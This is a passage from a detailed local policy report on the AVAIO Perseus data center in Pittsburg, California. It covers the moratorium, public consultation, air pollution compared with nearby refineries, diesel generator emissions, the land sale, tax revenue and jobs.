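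Davis's email, the most thorough of these replies, answered one resident's questions on 15 subjects, from wildfire and evacuation routes to tribal lands, often with page numbers from the EIR. The resident's first concern was fire. Davis wrote that each generator would have its own fire suppression system inside a fire-resistant building, and that AVAIO would have to keep the surrounding grass and weeds cut. He also committed the city to a public dashboard on the data center's operations, an idea someone had suggested to him a few weeks earlier.

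His answer on property values was one of the weaker ones. He cited a George Mason University study that found higher prices for homes closer to data centers. But according to the passage he quoted, developers choose places with good roads and reliable utilities, close to jobs and airports, and home buyers like those things too. Those advantages could explain the higher prices even if the data centers had no effect, so the study shouldn't reassure someone who already owns a house beside the golf course.

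In September, council member Arlene Kobata said a woman had confronted her about the data center at a public event, grabbed her and shoved her several times. Kobata said she and others involved with the project had also received harassing emails and death threats. She had supported Perseus while on the planning commission but wasn't on the council when it voted in 2024. She said the threats hadn't changed her mind. Adams condemned the threats and said residents could oppose the project without violence.

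By then the city had paused action on Perseus while it consulted residents, according to Maxwell. It had no power to pause the state agencies. In August, two months after the big meeting, the state posted the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Pittsburg Data Hub Project (Lake or Streambed Alteration Agreement No. EPIMS-CCA-60813-R3)* (2026), a notice that the department had agreed to let AVAIO clear and fill seasonal wetlands for the project.

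### A moratorium that leaves Perseus alone

The council adopted its moratorium at a special meeting on 26 October, as Quintana reported. The meeting was eight days before the election in which some of the June speakers had promised to replace council members. The moratorium covers only future construction phases, so it did not satisfy residents who wanted the council to stop Perseus.

Some speakers in June asked for a two-year moratorium on the second and third phases. The council has now imposed a 45-day one, which ends on 10 December 2026 unless at least four of the five council members vote to extend it.

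The council has a strong legal reason to leave Perseus out. In 2024 it approved a vesting tentative map, a subdivision plan that lets a developer build for a limited time under the local rules that applied when the city accepted its application. A developer normally needs building permits to have a vested right, but the map protects AVAIO well before it has them.

A city can override a vesting map to protect people from danger to their health or safety. But Pittsburg had certified an environmental impact report that found no significant harm once AVAIO took the required measures. It had then accepted the state's study of the building, which reached the same conclusion. If the council had declared Perseus an immediate threat, AVAIO could have cited the city's own documents against the city in court and pointed out that the city had sold it the land for this purpose.

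The second and third phases are easier to stop because the settlement described their uses as still undecided. But the vesting map covers the whole technology park, so AVAIO could argue that it protects the later phases as well, and the 2024 EIR also covered them. The company has little reason to sue over a 45-day pause, but a permanent ban would give it more reason because it could end its hopes of expanding to 500 MW.

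### Were residents consulted too late?

Many residents complain that they heard about Perseus too late. Mark Linde, who knew about it from the beginning, complains that residents had too little say.

Officials did not keep the project secret, despite the accusation that they did. The city met the legal requirements for public notice by posting notices in public places, including City Hall and the library. Davis told Tenorio Molina that the city had gone "above and beyond" with public hearings and email blasts, and later wrote that community meetings had taken place from 2018 until the votes in late 2024. The state then took comments in the fall of 2025, and the zoning administrator held a public hearing on changes to Perseus four months before the June protest.

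But a lawful notice can still fail to reach people. The project had been public for eight years when many neighbors first heard of it on social media. The city communicated badly, even if the neighbors might have paid more attention. In 2024 the council voted on the "Pittsburg Technology Park Specific Plan," and the state reviewed the "AVAIO Pittsburg Backup Generating Facility," so someone skimming a list of public notices could have missed that either involved a data center. The council also voted the day before a presidential election, which was a poor time to get people's attention.

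Linde's complaint has more support. He attended many meetings, but the best-documented changes to Perseus came from a lawsuit, which produced the noise measures and the $750,000, and from the regional water board, which required new wetlands on the site. Residents may have influenced smaller details over the years, but in 2024 all five council members approved the park with a data center assumed in its first phase.

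The 2026 protest got more out of the city in a few months, including the web page, the promise of a dashboard and the moratorium, but it came too late to affect the main decisions on Perseus. People who missed the 2024 vote could still have commented on the building in 2025, but only if they knew about the comment period. Speakers at the June meeting wanted the city to put up four-by-eight-foot signs, as real estate agents do, on any land where a developer proposes to build. The signs would have cost the city very little.

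## Would a data center pollute its neighbors as a refinery does?

In a normal year, the Perseus data center would put far less pollution into Pittsburg's air than a refinery would. The gap would narrow if its diesel generators ran for long periods, and a larger group of data centers on the same site could exceed limits that Perseus stays under. Perseus's neighbors might notice the constant noise more than the exhaust.

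### The air people already breathe

The Air District has only three official monitors in the county for PM2.5, airborne particles under 2.5 micrometers across that reach deep into the lungs. Residents have put up hundreds of their own sensors, but mostly in whiter, better-educated and less polluted neighborhoods.

Rowland, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Climate Vulnerability and Air Pollution in Contra Costa County*, tried to fill the gaps. The researchers, most of them from the Oakland institute PSE Healthy Energy, placed 50 low-cost sensors at homes, schools and a fire department. They combined readings from September 2023 to May 2025 with data from about 700 privately owned sensors. After correcting for known errors, they estimated the pollution level in each small census area and weighted the results by population.

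| City | Average PM2.5 (micrograms per cubic meter) | Days above 35 micrograms |
|---|---|---|
| San Pablo | 8.42 | 7 |
| Richmond | 7.04 | 5 |
| Pittsburg | 6.83 | 4 |
| Oakley | 6.80 | 3 |
| Antioch | 6.51 | 4 |
| Martinez | 5.60 | 4 |
| Lafayette | 4.59 | 2 |

(The study's summary gives 8–9 micrograms for the worst cities, but in its city-by-city results only San Pablo is above 8.)

All of these averages are below the federal annual limit of 9 micrograms. But *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), a study of the health effects of AI, points out that air that meets the federal limit can still fail the World Health Organization's guideline of 5. Pittsburg's air fails that guideline. Lafayette, where Miguel Alvarado suggested that developers take their data centers, meets it and has about a third less of this pollution than Pittsburg.

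The pattern doesn't follow the refineries closely. San Pablo had the worst air but has no refinery, though it borders Richmond, which has one. San Pablo's pollution levels were furthest above Richmond's in the middle of the day, so the researchers suspected freeway traffic. Martinez, a refinery town, had cleaner air than Oakley. This suggests that refineries are only one of several large sources, though wind can carry their pollution past the nearest town, so these comparisons don't rule them out as a cause. Rowland and colleagues also list the port, the coal terminal, power plants, wood smoke and gas appliances, but don't estimate how much each contributes.

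Oakley's average was almost the same as Pittsburg's, although Karen Decou's petition described the air in her Oakley neighborhood as clean. The study can't show what the air is like on Decou's street, but the city as a whole has a stronger case that pollution already burdens it than its residents seemed to think.

Hispanic and Black residents of the county were exposed to about 20% more PM2.5 on average than white residents. Differences by income were small and not statistically significant, and where people lived mattered more than race or income.

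The worst days all came in September 2023 and December 2024. The researchers suspect fireworks, wood fires or bursts of industrial activity, made worse in winter by still air. They found no sign of wildfire smoke in those 22 months, so the averages may understate what people breathe in a bad fire year such as 2020, when smoke kept Richmond above 100 micrograms for a week. Low-cost sensors are also less precise than official monitors, and regulators can't use them to decide whether a city meets the federal limit.

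### Cancer risk beside the Chevron refinery

PM2.5 readings don't measure the toxic chemicals that worry many of Chevron's neighbors. The Bay Area Air District (2026) published a preliminary assessment of these chemicals on 25 August. Such assessments use a plant's emissions to model how the chemicals spread, then calculate the risk to people who breathe them for a long time.

The highest estimated cancer risk was 37 in a million. If a million people breathed the refinery's emissions for a lifetime at the worst-affected spot, about 37 more of them would be expected to develop cancer. As Richmondside noted, this is a worst case, not a citywide average. About two in five Americans develop cancer at some point, so the refinery would add very little to any one person's risk. But the estimate is nearly four times the level at which the district requires a plant to act, which is 10 in a million.

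Small leaks contribute more to this estimate than flares do, so the flares that residents photograph, though the most visible pollution, may not be the most dangerous. About 74% of the cancer risk comes from one chemical, benzo[a]pyrene, which escapes through pipe fittings and storage tanks. The short-term risk, which was also above the district's limit, comes mainly from benzene evaporating from the refinery's wastewater treatment.

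The public had until 23 November to comment, and the district may still raise or lower the estimates. If it confirms them, Chevron must submit a plan to bring the risks below the limits or install the best available controls. The assessment doesn't count the heart and lung disease that PM2.5 can cause, so the figure of 37 in a million leaves out some of the harm the refinery might do.

### Asthma and low birth weight

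Shiva Mishek of CBE cited asthma, heart disease and low birth weights along the industrial corridor as reasons to refuse data centers. Neither the PSE study nor the Air District's assessment measured how common these conditions are. But Rowland and colleagues cite research linking PM2.5 to heart and lung disease and poor birth outcomes, which makes Mishek's concern plausible.

California's CalEnviroScreen index combines pollution with measures of poverty and health, including asthma and low birth weight. The City of Pittsburg's *Draft Environmental Impact Report* gives the scores around the Perseus site. Most of the technology park lies in a census tract at the 47th percentile statewide. The northern part, where Perseus would go, is at the 54th and the southern part at the 74th. Neighborhoods north of Highway 4 scored high for diesel exhaust, traffic and toxic releases. Pittsburg has heavily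 burdened areas, but the old golf course isn't in the worst of them.

A combined score can't show how many children on a street have asthma. Even a reliable asthma rate wouldn't show what caused the illness, because smoking, damp housing, traffic and poor medical care can all contribute, and some of these also affect birth weight. High rates do mean that more people would be vulnerable to further pollution, whatever made them ill.

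To estimate the refineries' share, researchers would need to compare similar people with different exposure, or the same neighborhoods before and after a refinery closed. Marathon's shutdown in Martinez made the second comparison possible, but it came during the pandemic, which changed traffic and hospital visits.

Bay Area Equity Atlas' *Inequity in the Air* estimates that oil refining in the county causes $71–140 million a year in health care costs. The range is wide because one industry's health effects are hard to separate from those of other causes.

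### Generator exhaust in an ordinary year

The main local source of air pollution at Perseus would be its 37 backup generators. Diesel engines emit fine particles (PM2.5) and nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog and more fine particles. California classifies diesel soot as a toxic air contaminant because it can cause cancer.

Each engine would have a catalyst to remove NOx and a filter to catch soot. The City of Pittsburg's *Air Quality Emissions Analysis*, an appendix to the EIR, estimates that the 37 engines would emit 4.39 tons of NOx and 0.18 tons of PM2.5 a year if each ran for 50 hours. The NOx estimate matches the engines' size and emission rate. A 4,309-horsepower engine that emits 0.5 grams of NOx per horsepower-hour produces about 108 kilograms in 50 hours, so 37 of them produce about 4 metric tons, or 4.39 US tons.

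Employees' cars and other small sources bring the total for Perseus to 4.6 tons of NOx and 0.3 tons of PM2.5. The Air District recommends that cities treat 10 tons a year of either as significant, so Perseus would emit less than half that threshold for NOx and about 3% of it for PM2.5.

The NOx calculation assumes that the catalyst works from the first minute, but catalysts need hot exhaust, and a routine test may end soon after the engine has warmed up. By the city's own figures, the engines emit NOx at more than 13 times the rate without the catalyst. If they spent about a tenth of their 50 hours at that higher rate, Perseus would pass 10 tons.

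But 50 hours is a maximum, and most operators test for less. In Virginia, which has far more data centers than California, a state report found that data centers' backup generators emitted only about 7% of what their permits allowed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes*. If Perseus's generators also emitted 7% of their permitted amount, they would emit around 0.3 tons of NOx in a normal year. This comparison is loose because Virginia's permits may allow more running hours.

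### Beside a refinery, a power plant and a factory

The Air District's August announcement gives the health risks from Chevron's refinery but not its annual emissions. Refineries of that size typically emit hundreds of tons each of NOx and PM2.5 a year. If Chevron's does too, Perseus's generators would emit roughly 1% as much NOx and perhaps 0.1% as much PM2.5. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but the difference is so large that better figures would probably still show the generators emitting far less.

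The gas-fired Los Medanos Energy Center in Pittsburg is already a larger source of pollution than Perseus would be. The Air District's 2004 *Permit Evaluation and Statement of Basis* describes the plant as able to emit more than 100 tons a year each of NOx and PM10, a category that includes slightly larger particles than PM2.5. These are potential emissions, not actual ones, but 100 tons is more than 20 times what the city expects from Perseus's generators.

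The tonnage of emissions is a poor guide to their danger, though. A ton of exhaust released 400 feet from a bedroom can do more harm than a ton released from a tall stack a mile away. The pollutant matters too. In the Chevron assessment, a single chemical accounted for most of the cancer risk.

The draft EIR estimates that manufacturing on the site would emit more fine particles (PM2.5) than Perseus but much less NOx. If the second phase of the technology park held manufacturing, it would emit 0.4 tons of PM2.5 a year, and the third phase would emit 0.5 tons, compared with 0.3 for Perseus. Most of the PM2.5 would come from vehicles. The city expected about 1,570 trips a day to the second phase and 1,670 to the third, compared with 344 to Perseus. Each manufacturing phase would emit 1.2 or 1.3 tons of NOx a year.

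The City of Pittsburg's *Final Program Environmental Impact Report for the Pittsburg Technology Park Specific Plan* (2024) names the data center alone as the "environmentally superior alternative." This is a limited endorsement, because the city was comparing one building on part of the land with several ways of developing more of it. Leaving the golf course empty would do the least harm, but when that is the case, California law requires a city to name the best of the other choices.

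### Longer power cuts and more data centers

The 50-hour estimate doesn't cover a long power cut or a second data center. The figures below scale it up, assuming the engines run at full power and their catalysts and filters always work.

| Situation | NOx, tons a year | PM2.5, tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Perseus, 50 hours per generator | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus one 24-hour power cut | 6.5 | 0.3 |
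| Perseus, 150 hours per generator | 13.2 | 0.5 |
| Data centers in all three phases, 50 hours | 14.0 | 0.6 |
| A 500 MW campus, 50 hours | 23.9 | 1.0 |
| Perseus running on diesel all year | about 770 | about 31 |
| Air District's recommended limit | 10 | 10 |

Perseus's generators would reach 10 tons of NOx after running for about 114 hours each. One long outage would stay under that total, but repeated shutoffs over a year, or a supply problem lasting several days, could exceed it. PM2.5 would stay far below its limit in every case except the last.

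A data center rivals a refinery only in the last case, and then mainly in NOx. Nobody has proposed running one that way in Pittsburg. Pittsburg Data Hub, LLC, AVAIO's subsidiary, told the Energy Commission that the generators would run only for maintenance, testing and emergency outages. It ruled out joining programs that pay businesses to use their own generators when the grid is short of power. That promise matters because the same engines could become a serious source of pollution if a later owner or a change in the rules allowed more hours.

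A yearly average can also obscure a day of heavy pollution. The city's analysis averages the generators' NOx over 365 days and compares the result, 24 pounds a day, with the Air District's limit of 54. This follows the district's guidance, because the limit is also a yearly average. But in a 24-hour power cut the engines could emit about 4,200 pounds. People with asthma would breathe that day's pollution, and neighboring businesses may be running generators too.

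The draft EIR is less useful for the later phases. It estimates that the finished technology park would emit 7.1 tons of NOx a year, which is under 10. For the second and third phases, the city's consultants tested research, manufacturing, an industrial park and offices, but not data centers, although the plan allows them in every phase. If all three phases held data centers with the same generators per square foot as Perseus, NOx would reach about 14 tons a year. At the 500 MW that AVAIO has mentioned for the site, it would reach about 24 tons. The city would have to review any such project before approving it, and shouldn't rely on the 7.1-ton estimate in that review.

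### What the health studies of Perseus found

Under the Air District's guidance, a single project's effect on people nearby is significant if the project would add more than 10 cancers per million people exposed, raise the yearly average of PM2.5 by more than 0.3 micrograms per cubic meter, or push an index of other illnesses above 1.

The draft EIR doesn't say where Perseus would fall on any of these. It says that calculating cancer risk requires knowing where the engines will be, and that "a conclusion regarding TAC [toxic air contaminant] exposure cannot be drawn at this time." Yet AVAIO had filed its plans for the generator yard with the Energy Commission in February 2024, and the city attached them to the same EIR. The most likely explanation is that the city was leaving Perseus to the commission, which was due to study the building separately.

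The California Energy Commission's *Summary Form for Electronic Document Submittal* reports that the commission's staff found in 2025 that AVAIO's project would cause no significant harm once the company took the required measures. The summary gives no cancer-risk figure, but the staff's estimate was presumably no higher than 10 in a million, compared with 37 in a million near Chevron. The summary lists "No known areas of controversy," although the Center for Biological Diversity had sued over the technology park the previous December.

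City officials could publish the estimated cancer risk at the nearest homes and at Rancho Medanos Junior High School, along with the number of generator hours used to calculate it, so that residents can see how much running time the reassurance depends on.

For the later phases, the EIR requires a health study if a project would attract diesel trucks once operating. The requirement doesn't mention diesel generators, which is odd in a plan built around a data center. Pittsburg's general plan partly covers such cases by requiring a health study for intensive projects within 1,000 feet of homes if they may bring heavy truck traffic or air pollution. The Air District would also examine the generators' engines before issuing permits.

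### Pollution from power plants

Perseus's demand for electricity could cause more air pollution than its generators do, but that pollution would come from power plants elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that diesel generators emit 200–600 times as much NOx per unit of electricity as gas-fired power plants. That range seems to describe engines without catalysts. With working catalysts, Perseus's generators would emit closer to 15–45 times as much. But they would run for a few dozen hours a year, while the data center would draw power for all 8,760 hours.

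AVAIO expects Perseus to use 71.4 MW on average when full. If gas plants supplied all of it, they would emit about 10–30 tons of NOx a year by the federation's ratio, several times as much as the generators. The real amount should be lower because California gets much of its electricity from solar, water, wind and nuclear power.

Some of that pollution could land in Pittsburg or Antioch, where Rowland and colleagues list the Marsh Landing gas plant among the local sources. Nobody can say how much, because the grid operator chooses among plants all over the state and might meet the extra demand with one in another county. AVAIO's promise to buy carbon-free power wouldn't rule out local pollution, since the company can keep that promise by buying renewable energy credits while a nearby gas plant runs on a hot evening.

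Perseus's electricity use would cause far more greenhouse gas emissions than its generators. The city estimated 80,216 metric tons a year from electricity at maximum use and 4,209 from the generators. The total is less than a tenth of the 898,000 metric tons that Richmond once estimated an expansion could add to the existing emissions from Chevron's refinery.

### Water and noise

Perseus should have little effect on Pittsburg's drinking water because AVAIO plans to use recycled water. Less is known about what data centers put into sewers. Virginia doesn't require them to test their wastewater for PFAS, long-lasting chemicals linked to health problems, according to Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026). The lack of required testing leaves open whether data centers release PFAS. In Pittsburg, the wastewater would go to Delta Diablo, which also supplies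 the recycled water, so the agency has reason to ask for tests. At the Chevron refinery, by contrast, the Air District has traced the short-term health risk to benzene from wastewater.

Noise would be the hardest effect for neighbors to escape. Kyri Baker, an energy researcher at the University of Colorado, said in ABC7 News' *Massive data center projects spark backlash and protest* (2026) that data centers have "a ton of fans running almost 24-7." The noise measures in AVAIO's lawsuit settlement should help, but a steady hum at night can bother people even when it isn't loud. Residents could reasonably ask the city to measure noise at the nearest homes before construction and again after the building opens.

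Baker also warned of a large rise in emissions around data centers, including off-grid ones that make their own electricity from carbon-intensive fuels. Perseus would be on the grid, so that part of the warning doesn't apply. Baker thought it was too early to know the full effects in Pittsburg.

### Fires and spills

A data center has much less fuel to burn than a refinery. Perseus could store about 368,600 gallons of diesel, roughly the volume the Chevron refinery processes in 50 minutes. Diesel also catches fire less easily than many of the liquids and gases in a refinery, and Perseus wouldn't keep it hot and under pressure in miles of pipe. It is very hard to imagine an accident there sending 15,000 people for medical treatment, as the 2012 Chevron fire did.

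Smaller accidents are possible. AVAIO plans double-walled fuel tanks with electronic leak detectors. Deliveries may be riskier, because a truck carrying up to 17,500 gallons would fill the tanks. According to the application, there would be no containment around the whole truck, but each filling point would have a basin to catch spills, and workers would block the storm drains beforehand. Pittsburg's storm drains carry water untreated into the Delta, so fuel that escaped the basins could reach it if workers forgot to block the drains.

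The building would also need batteries to keep the computers running until the generators start. A battery fire can produce toxic smoke and take a long time to put out, so the resident who put fire first on her list of questions for the city had a reasonable concern. Such a fire would probably be limited to one building, with some smoke reaching the people living nearby.

### Health studies from Virginia

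Most of the evidence about health near data centers comes from Virginia, and most of it is forecasts. In June 2026, Axios reported on a Washington Post analysis of emissions permits for thousands of diesel generators there. The analysis found that pollution from the generators could worsen breathing problems and contribute to early deaths even if they rarely ran. Axios added that none of the recent reports said Virginia's data centers were causing widespread environmental harm.

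Those findings are compatible, because a small increase in risk spread over millions of people can mean some early deaths without a noticeable effect in any one neighborhood. The estimated harm also depends on how much the generators actually emit. If the 7% figure is typical, a study that uses the maximum in a permit could overstate the harm many times over.

The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, published a study of a data center with its own gas turbines, using the highest yearly emissions the permit allowed. State regulators criticized the study and issued their own report. The group defended its method in *Clouds of Data and Pollution*, saying that it was projecting what would happen if regulators approved more on-site power plants and that the state was only defending one permit.

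A regulator deciding on a permit should know the worst case it would be allowing, but a resident who wants to know what the air is like now needs measurements or real operating hours. Neither approach shows whether the Pittsburg data center would pollute its neighbors, because it would take its power from the grid. The draft EIR says no project in the technology park may add natural gas infrastructure, which should rule out turbines like those in Virginia. Oakley and Richmond have no such plan for a particular site, so if either city ever allows data centers, a ban on gas turbines would probably protect its air more than a limit on building size.

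### Does a small addition matter more in a polluted place?

Opponents can accept nearly all of these numbers and still object that Perseus would add to Pittsburg's cumulative burden. Kneese and Marrinan report a version of this argument from Masheika Allgood, a lawyer and former Nvidia manager. Allgood says companies use California's exemption for small power plants to build 99 MW data centers whose diesel generators pollute places that already have poor air.

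California's courts have accepted part of this argument. In a 2002 case brought by CBE, the Court of Appeal wrote that the worse an area's environment already is, the less a project should have to add before its share of the harm counts as significant. The Air District quotes the ruling in its guidance, which Pittsburg attached to its EIR, and tells cities not to excuse a project's pollution by comparing it with a much larger problem. Pittsburg therefore couldn't defend Perseus just by pointing out that Chevron pollutes more.

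Under the same guidance, adding "one additional molecule" doesn't make a project's impact significant. A city has to decide how much added pollution is significant. The district suggests limits for single projects and also for all local sources combined. The combined limits are a cancer risk of 100 in a million and 0.8 micrograms of PM2.5.

The average difference between Pittsburg's air and Lafayette's is 2.24 micrograms, so a single project just under the 0.3-microgram limit could raise pollution at the nearest homes by more than an eighth of that difference. A few such projects on one street would make the air there substantially worse. The district's 10-ton limit is the same everywhere in the Bay Area, which is hard to reconcile with the court's idea that limits should be lower in more polluted places.

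Opponents have a stronger health argument when they point to the health of the people near a site than when they point to the smokestacks nearby. Research doesn't generally show that an extra microgram of PM2.5 does more harm in dirty air than in clean air, and some studies suggest it does less. But it can do more harm where more people already have asthma or heart disease, or can't afford air filters and medical care. Residents can also object on grounds of fairness to taking another share of the region's pollution, even if each microgram harms them no more than it would harm someone in Lafayette.

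The usual reply is that officials should deal with the largest sources first. Inside Climate News' *Mapping Unequal Climate Risks in a Northern California County* reports that oil and gas operations accounted for 68% of nearly 500 air quality violations issued since January 2025. Requiring Chevron to cut its cancer risk from 37 in a million to below 10 would help the people living where that risk is highest far more than any decision about a data center. In San Pablo, the largest gains might come from cleaner trucks.

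That is a good argument about how the Air District should spend its time, but a weaker one for approving Perseus. Richmond is about 20 miles from the golf course, so cleaning up the refinery would do little for people living beside the course. Officials can address both, because the Air District regulates Chevron and Pittsburg's council decides what gets built in Pittsburg. Preventing a new source of pollution is also much easier than removing an old one, as the refinery campaigners found.

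Perseus already has its main approvals, so the useful question now is how to keep its generators' exhaust as low as the city predicted. Pittsburg has promised a public dashboard on the data center's operations. If it showed how long each engine had run and whether the catalyst had been working, neighbors could compare the generators' emissions with the 4.39 tons in the EIR.

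## Why do developers choose these towns, and what would the towns gain?

AVAIO seems to have chosen Pittsburg for its electricity, its land and a city government that wanted the project. There is little evidence that the company looked for a town whose residents wouldn't object. Perseus could bring the city a few million dollars a year and the building trades a large construction job, but it would probably employ fewer than 200 people once it opened.

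### Where the data centers are now

The Bay Area's data centers cluster in Santa Clara County, especially in the city of Santa Clara. CoStar reported in March 2025 that the city had more than 50 of them in less than 20 square miles, and the property firm CBRE ranks it the country's third-largest data center market, after Northern Virginia and Dallas. Santa Clara owns its electric utility, Silicon Valley Power, which charges considerably less than PG&E. Data centers now use about 60% of the city's power. In 2024 the utility's chief, Manuel Pineda, warned the city council that the utility couldn't supply every data center then applying to build there.

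Santa Clara is much richer than Pittsburg, and Loudoun County, at the center of the Northern Virginia cluster, has one of the highest household incomes in the United States. So the industry doesn't build only where people are too poor to refuse. But Santa Clara's first data centers date from the early 2000s, when fewer people objected to them, so they may not be a good guide to where a developer would build today.

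Some developers are now looking at the East Bay. In 2024 STACK Infrastructure proposed a 310,000-square-foot data center in Hayward, which CoStar described as a historically working-class suburb, like Pittsburg. But two projects are too few to show a pattern, and most of the new demand PG&E has received is still around San José.

### What attracted AVAIO

AVAIO said it looked to Pittsburg because the city, like Santa Clara, has a public utility. In a press release after the council's 2024 vote, AVAIO Digital (2024) promised tenants electricity rates competitive with Santa Clara's and access to seven high-voltage lines. The company presented the site as a way to avoid Santa Clara's shortages of land and power.

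The company also advertised the site's location, but the distances it gave changed. The 2024 release put the site 45 miles from San Francisco and 60 from Santa Clara. A year later, AVAIO Digital (2025) gave 35 miles to San Francisco and 45 to Santa Clara and its neighbors.

These sales pitches are decent evidence of what AVAIO thought its customers wanted, but poor evidence about opposition, because no company would advertise that it expected the neighbors to put up with a project. But AVAIO did write that Pittsburg "strongly supported" the project and had offered "competitive economic incentives." In that sense, the activists are right that developers pick towns where they expect support. That support came from the city government, which had been trying to attract employers to the golf course since 2018. CEQAnet's *Pittsburg Technology Park Specific Plan* records the city's proposal to rezone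 the land from open space to limited industrial use to create jobs.

Lafayette and Walnut Creek, which Miguel Alvarado suggested, are in PG&E's territory, so a developer who wanted a city utility would have had little interest in them even if the towns had welcomed a data center. Palo Alto and Alameda are better comparisons because both are richer than Pittsburg and own their utilities, and Palo Alto is in Silicon Valley. But neither is likely to have 76 empty acres at a price close to Pittsburg's. Cheap land can draw a developer to a poorer town even if the developer never considers who lives there.

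### Intent and outcome

The power lines probably have a similar effect. Several of them meet in Pittsburg largely because PG&E built a big power plant on the waterfront in the 1950s, and decades later they helped attract a data center. AVAIO could have ignored residents' race and income and still chosen a town that had already lived with a power plant. Environmental justice groups object to that outcome whatever the developer intended.

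Activists also have reason to suspect intent. In 1984 the consulting firm Cerrell Associates advised California's waste management board on where garbage-burning plants would meet the least resistance. It pointed to poorer and less educated neighborhoods and recommended avoiding middle- and upper-income ones. No comparable document about AVAIO seems to have come out, and it would be unfair to assume one exists.

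Research hasn't yet settled whether data centers go disproportionately to poor or minority communities. Kneese and Marrinan's comparison with earlier industries is a historical argument. *Data Center Boom Risks Health of Already Vulnerable Communities* (Marrinan, 2025) is a commentary on the risks to communities that host data centers, and it can't show whether those communities were more likely than others to get one.

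Researchers studying this would face some awkward choices. Most of Santa Clara's residents are people of color, but the city is rich, so its 50 data centers would support the claim about race and undercut the one about poverty. Researchers would need to know who lived near each site when the developer chose it, since neighborhoods change afterwards, and to compare each site with similar places that didn't get a data center. If they matched places by land price and power lines, they might find no sign of targeting and could miss the history that activists are complaining about, because earlier decisions about where to put heavy industry helped determine both.

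Contra Costa is a very small sample, but it counts against the simplest version of Sue Wilson's argument about poorer cities. If developers mainly wanted a town with little power to refuse, Richmond would be an obvious candidate, yet nobody has proposed a data center there. In Oakley, the richest of the three cities, a developer wanted the option to build one. However, Richmond's long record of fighting Chevron may have put developers off.

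### The land sale

In July 2022 Pittsburg's council approved selling part of the 175-acre golf course to an AVAIO subsidiary for $16.7 million, according to CommercialSearch's *$800M Data Center Campus Gets Green Light*. CoStar later wrote that AVAIO had purchased the site for that sum. But in June 2026 the company still owed money for the site, by then much less than $16.7 million.

Jordan Davis, the city's economic development director, wrote that the $16.7 million land price was "actually reduced to around $10.5 million," a cut of about 37%, in an email published in Contra Costa News' *Pittsburg Launches Webpage on AVAIO Data Center* (2026). He gave no reason in the email. If both prices cover the full 76 acres, the price per acre fell from about $220,000 to $138,000.

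Davis thought it was misleading to call the deferred payment a "loan," because no tax dollars went to AVAIO, which must pay the interest whatever happens to the project. But a buyer still benefits from having years to pay, and the size of that benefit depends on the interest rate, which isn't in the email.

Davis also said that the state's Surplus Land Act had set a deadline for completing the sale. The act generally requires cities to offer spare land to builders of affordable housing before anyone else. He probably meant a provision that let cities finish older deals under looser rules by the end of 2022. The act's priority for housing is relevant because residents told the council in June that they would rather have housing on the site.

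The price cut and the deferral may be the "economic incentives" that AVAIO advertised, or there may be others. Davis offered to put the financial agreements on the city's website. Residents need them to work out what the city gains overall, because the $6.2 million price cut alone would offset more than three years of the property tax the city expects from Perseus.

### Property tax

AVAIO expects to invest more than $800 million in Perseus. Davis used a round figure of $1 billion, which at California's basic 1% rate would produce $10 million a year in property tax. He wrote that the city gets 18.3% of that and the county fire district 14.25%. The table applies his percentages to both investment figures.

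| Who gets the tax each year | $800 million project | $1 billion project |
|---|---|---|
| City of Pittsburg | $1.5 million | $1.8 million |
| County fire district | $1.1 million | $1.4 million |
| Schools, county and other agencies | $5.4 million | $6.7 million |
| Total | $8.0 million | $10.0 million |

Pittsburg would therefore get $1.8 million of the $10 million. That would be about 3% of a $60 million general fund, a plausible size for a city of 76,000 people. It could pay for a fair amount of the road paving and youth soccer fields that Davis mentioned to Local News Matters, but it wouldn't change the city's finances much. Local schools may gain less than the table suggests, because California usually reduces its aid to a school district as the district's property tax rises.

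Davis's estimate could be too low, because California also taxes business equipment, and the computers in an AI data center can be worth more than the building. But their taxable value falls quickly as they age, so this revenue would depend on how often the tenant replaced them.

Perseus would bring Pittsburg about as much revenue as Oakley expects from the Bridgehead warehouses after the cost of services, and it would use about an eighth of the land. A council that wants revenue from a small site therefore has good reason to favor data centers.

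### Sales tax and electricity revenue

Sales tax on equipment could add substantially to Pittsburg's revenue. Cities generally receive 1% of taxable sales, so each $100 million of servers could produce about $1 million for the city. But the state credits some purchases to the seller's location or to a countywide pool, and Pittsburg would receive only part of that money. The tax would come in bursts, when the tenant filled the building and when it replaced the servers.

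Selling electricity to Perseus may be worth more to Pittsburg than property tax. Santa Clara's utility pays about $33 million a year into that city's general fund, and around $16 million of that comes from data centers, according to *Data Centers in the City of Santa Clara*, a fact sheet on the benefits of data centers. Davis expects revenue from the sales to Perseus to help fund community projects in Pittsburg.

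Santa Clara takes 5% of its utility's revenue. If Perseus used the 71.4 MW that AVAIO expects on average and paid 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, its bill would be about $75 million a year, and Pittsburg would get $3.75 million of that if it also took 5%. Both the price and Pittsburg's percentage are assumptions. AVAIO came for cheap electricity, so Pittsburg may not have much room to add a margin.

Santa Clara's households buy cheap power from the same city utility that serves its data centers, while Pittsburg's households buy theirs from PG&E. As Davis pointed out, that protects Pittsburg's households if the city utility has to raise its rates. But it also means that a data center would get cheaper electricity than nearby households.

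### Permanent jobs

AVAIO's 2024 release promised "well-paying union jobs" and work for local contractors but gave no numbers. The city's forecast of 344 vehicle trips a day gives a rough upper limit for permanent jobs. Most workers would make at least two trips, so no more than about 170 people could drive to work there on a given day, even with no other visitors. The forecast seems to be based on a standard planning rate of about one trip per 1,000 square feet, not on AVAIO's staffing plans. A reasonable guess is 50 to 150 jobs in total.

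| Site | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|
| Chevron refinery, Richmond | About 3,000 |
| Bridgehead warehouses, Oakley (planned) | About 2,000 |
| Marathon refinery, Martinez, before it closed | About 700 |
| Phillips 66 biofuel refinery, Rodeo | 650 |
| Perseus (planned) | Perhaps 50–150 |

Pittsburg's steel mill employed thousands of people in the middle of the 20th century and several hundred in its last years. Perseus wouldn't replace those jobs. Davis told CoStar that with the old industries gone, it had become much harder for people to find jobs in their hometown.

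Perseus compares better on jobs per acre, which matters if the city is short of land. Chevron has about one worker per acre. With 100 employees on 22 acres, Perseus would have between four and five, though Bridgehead would have about twelve.

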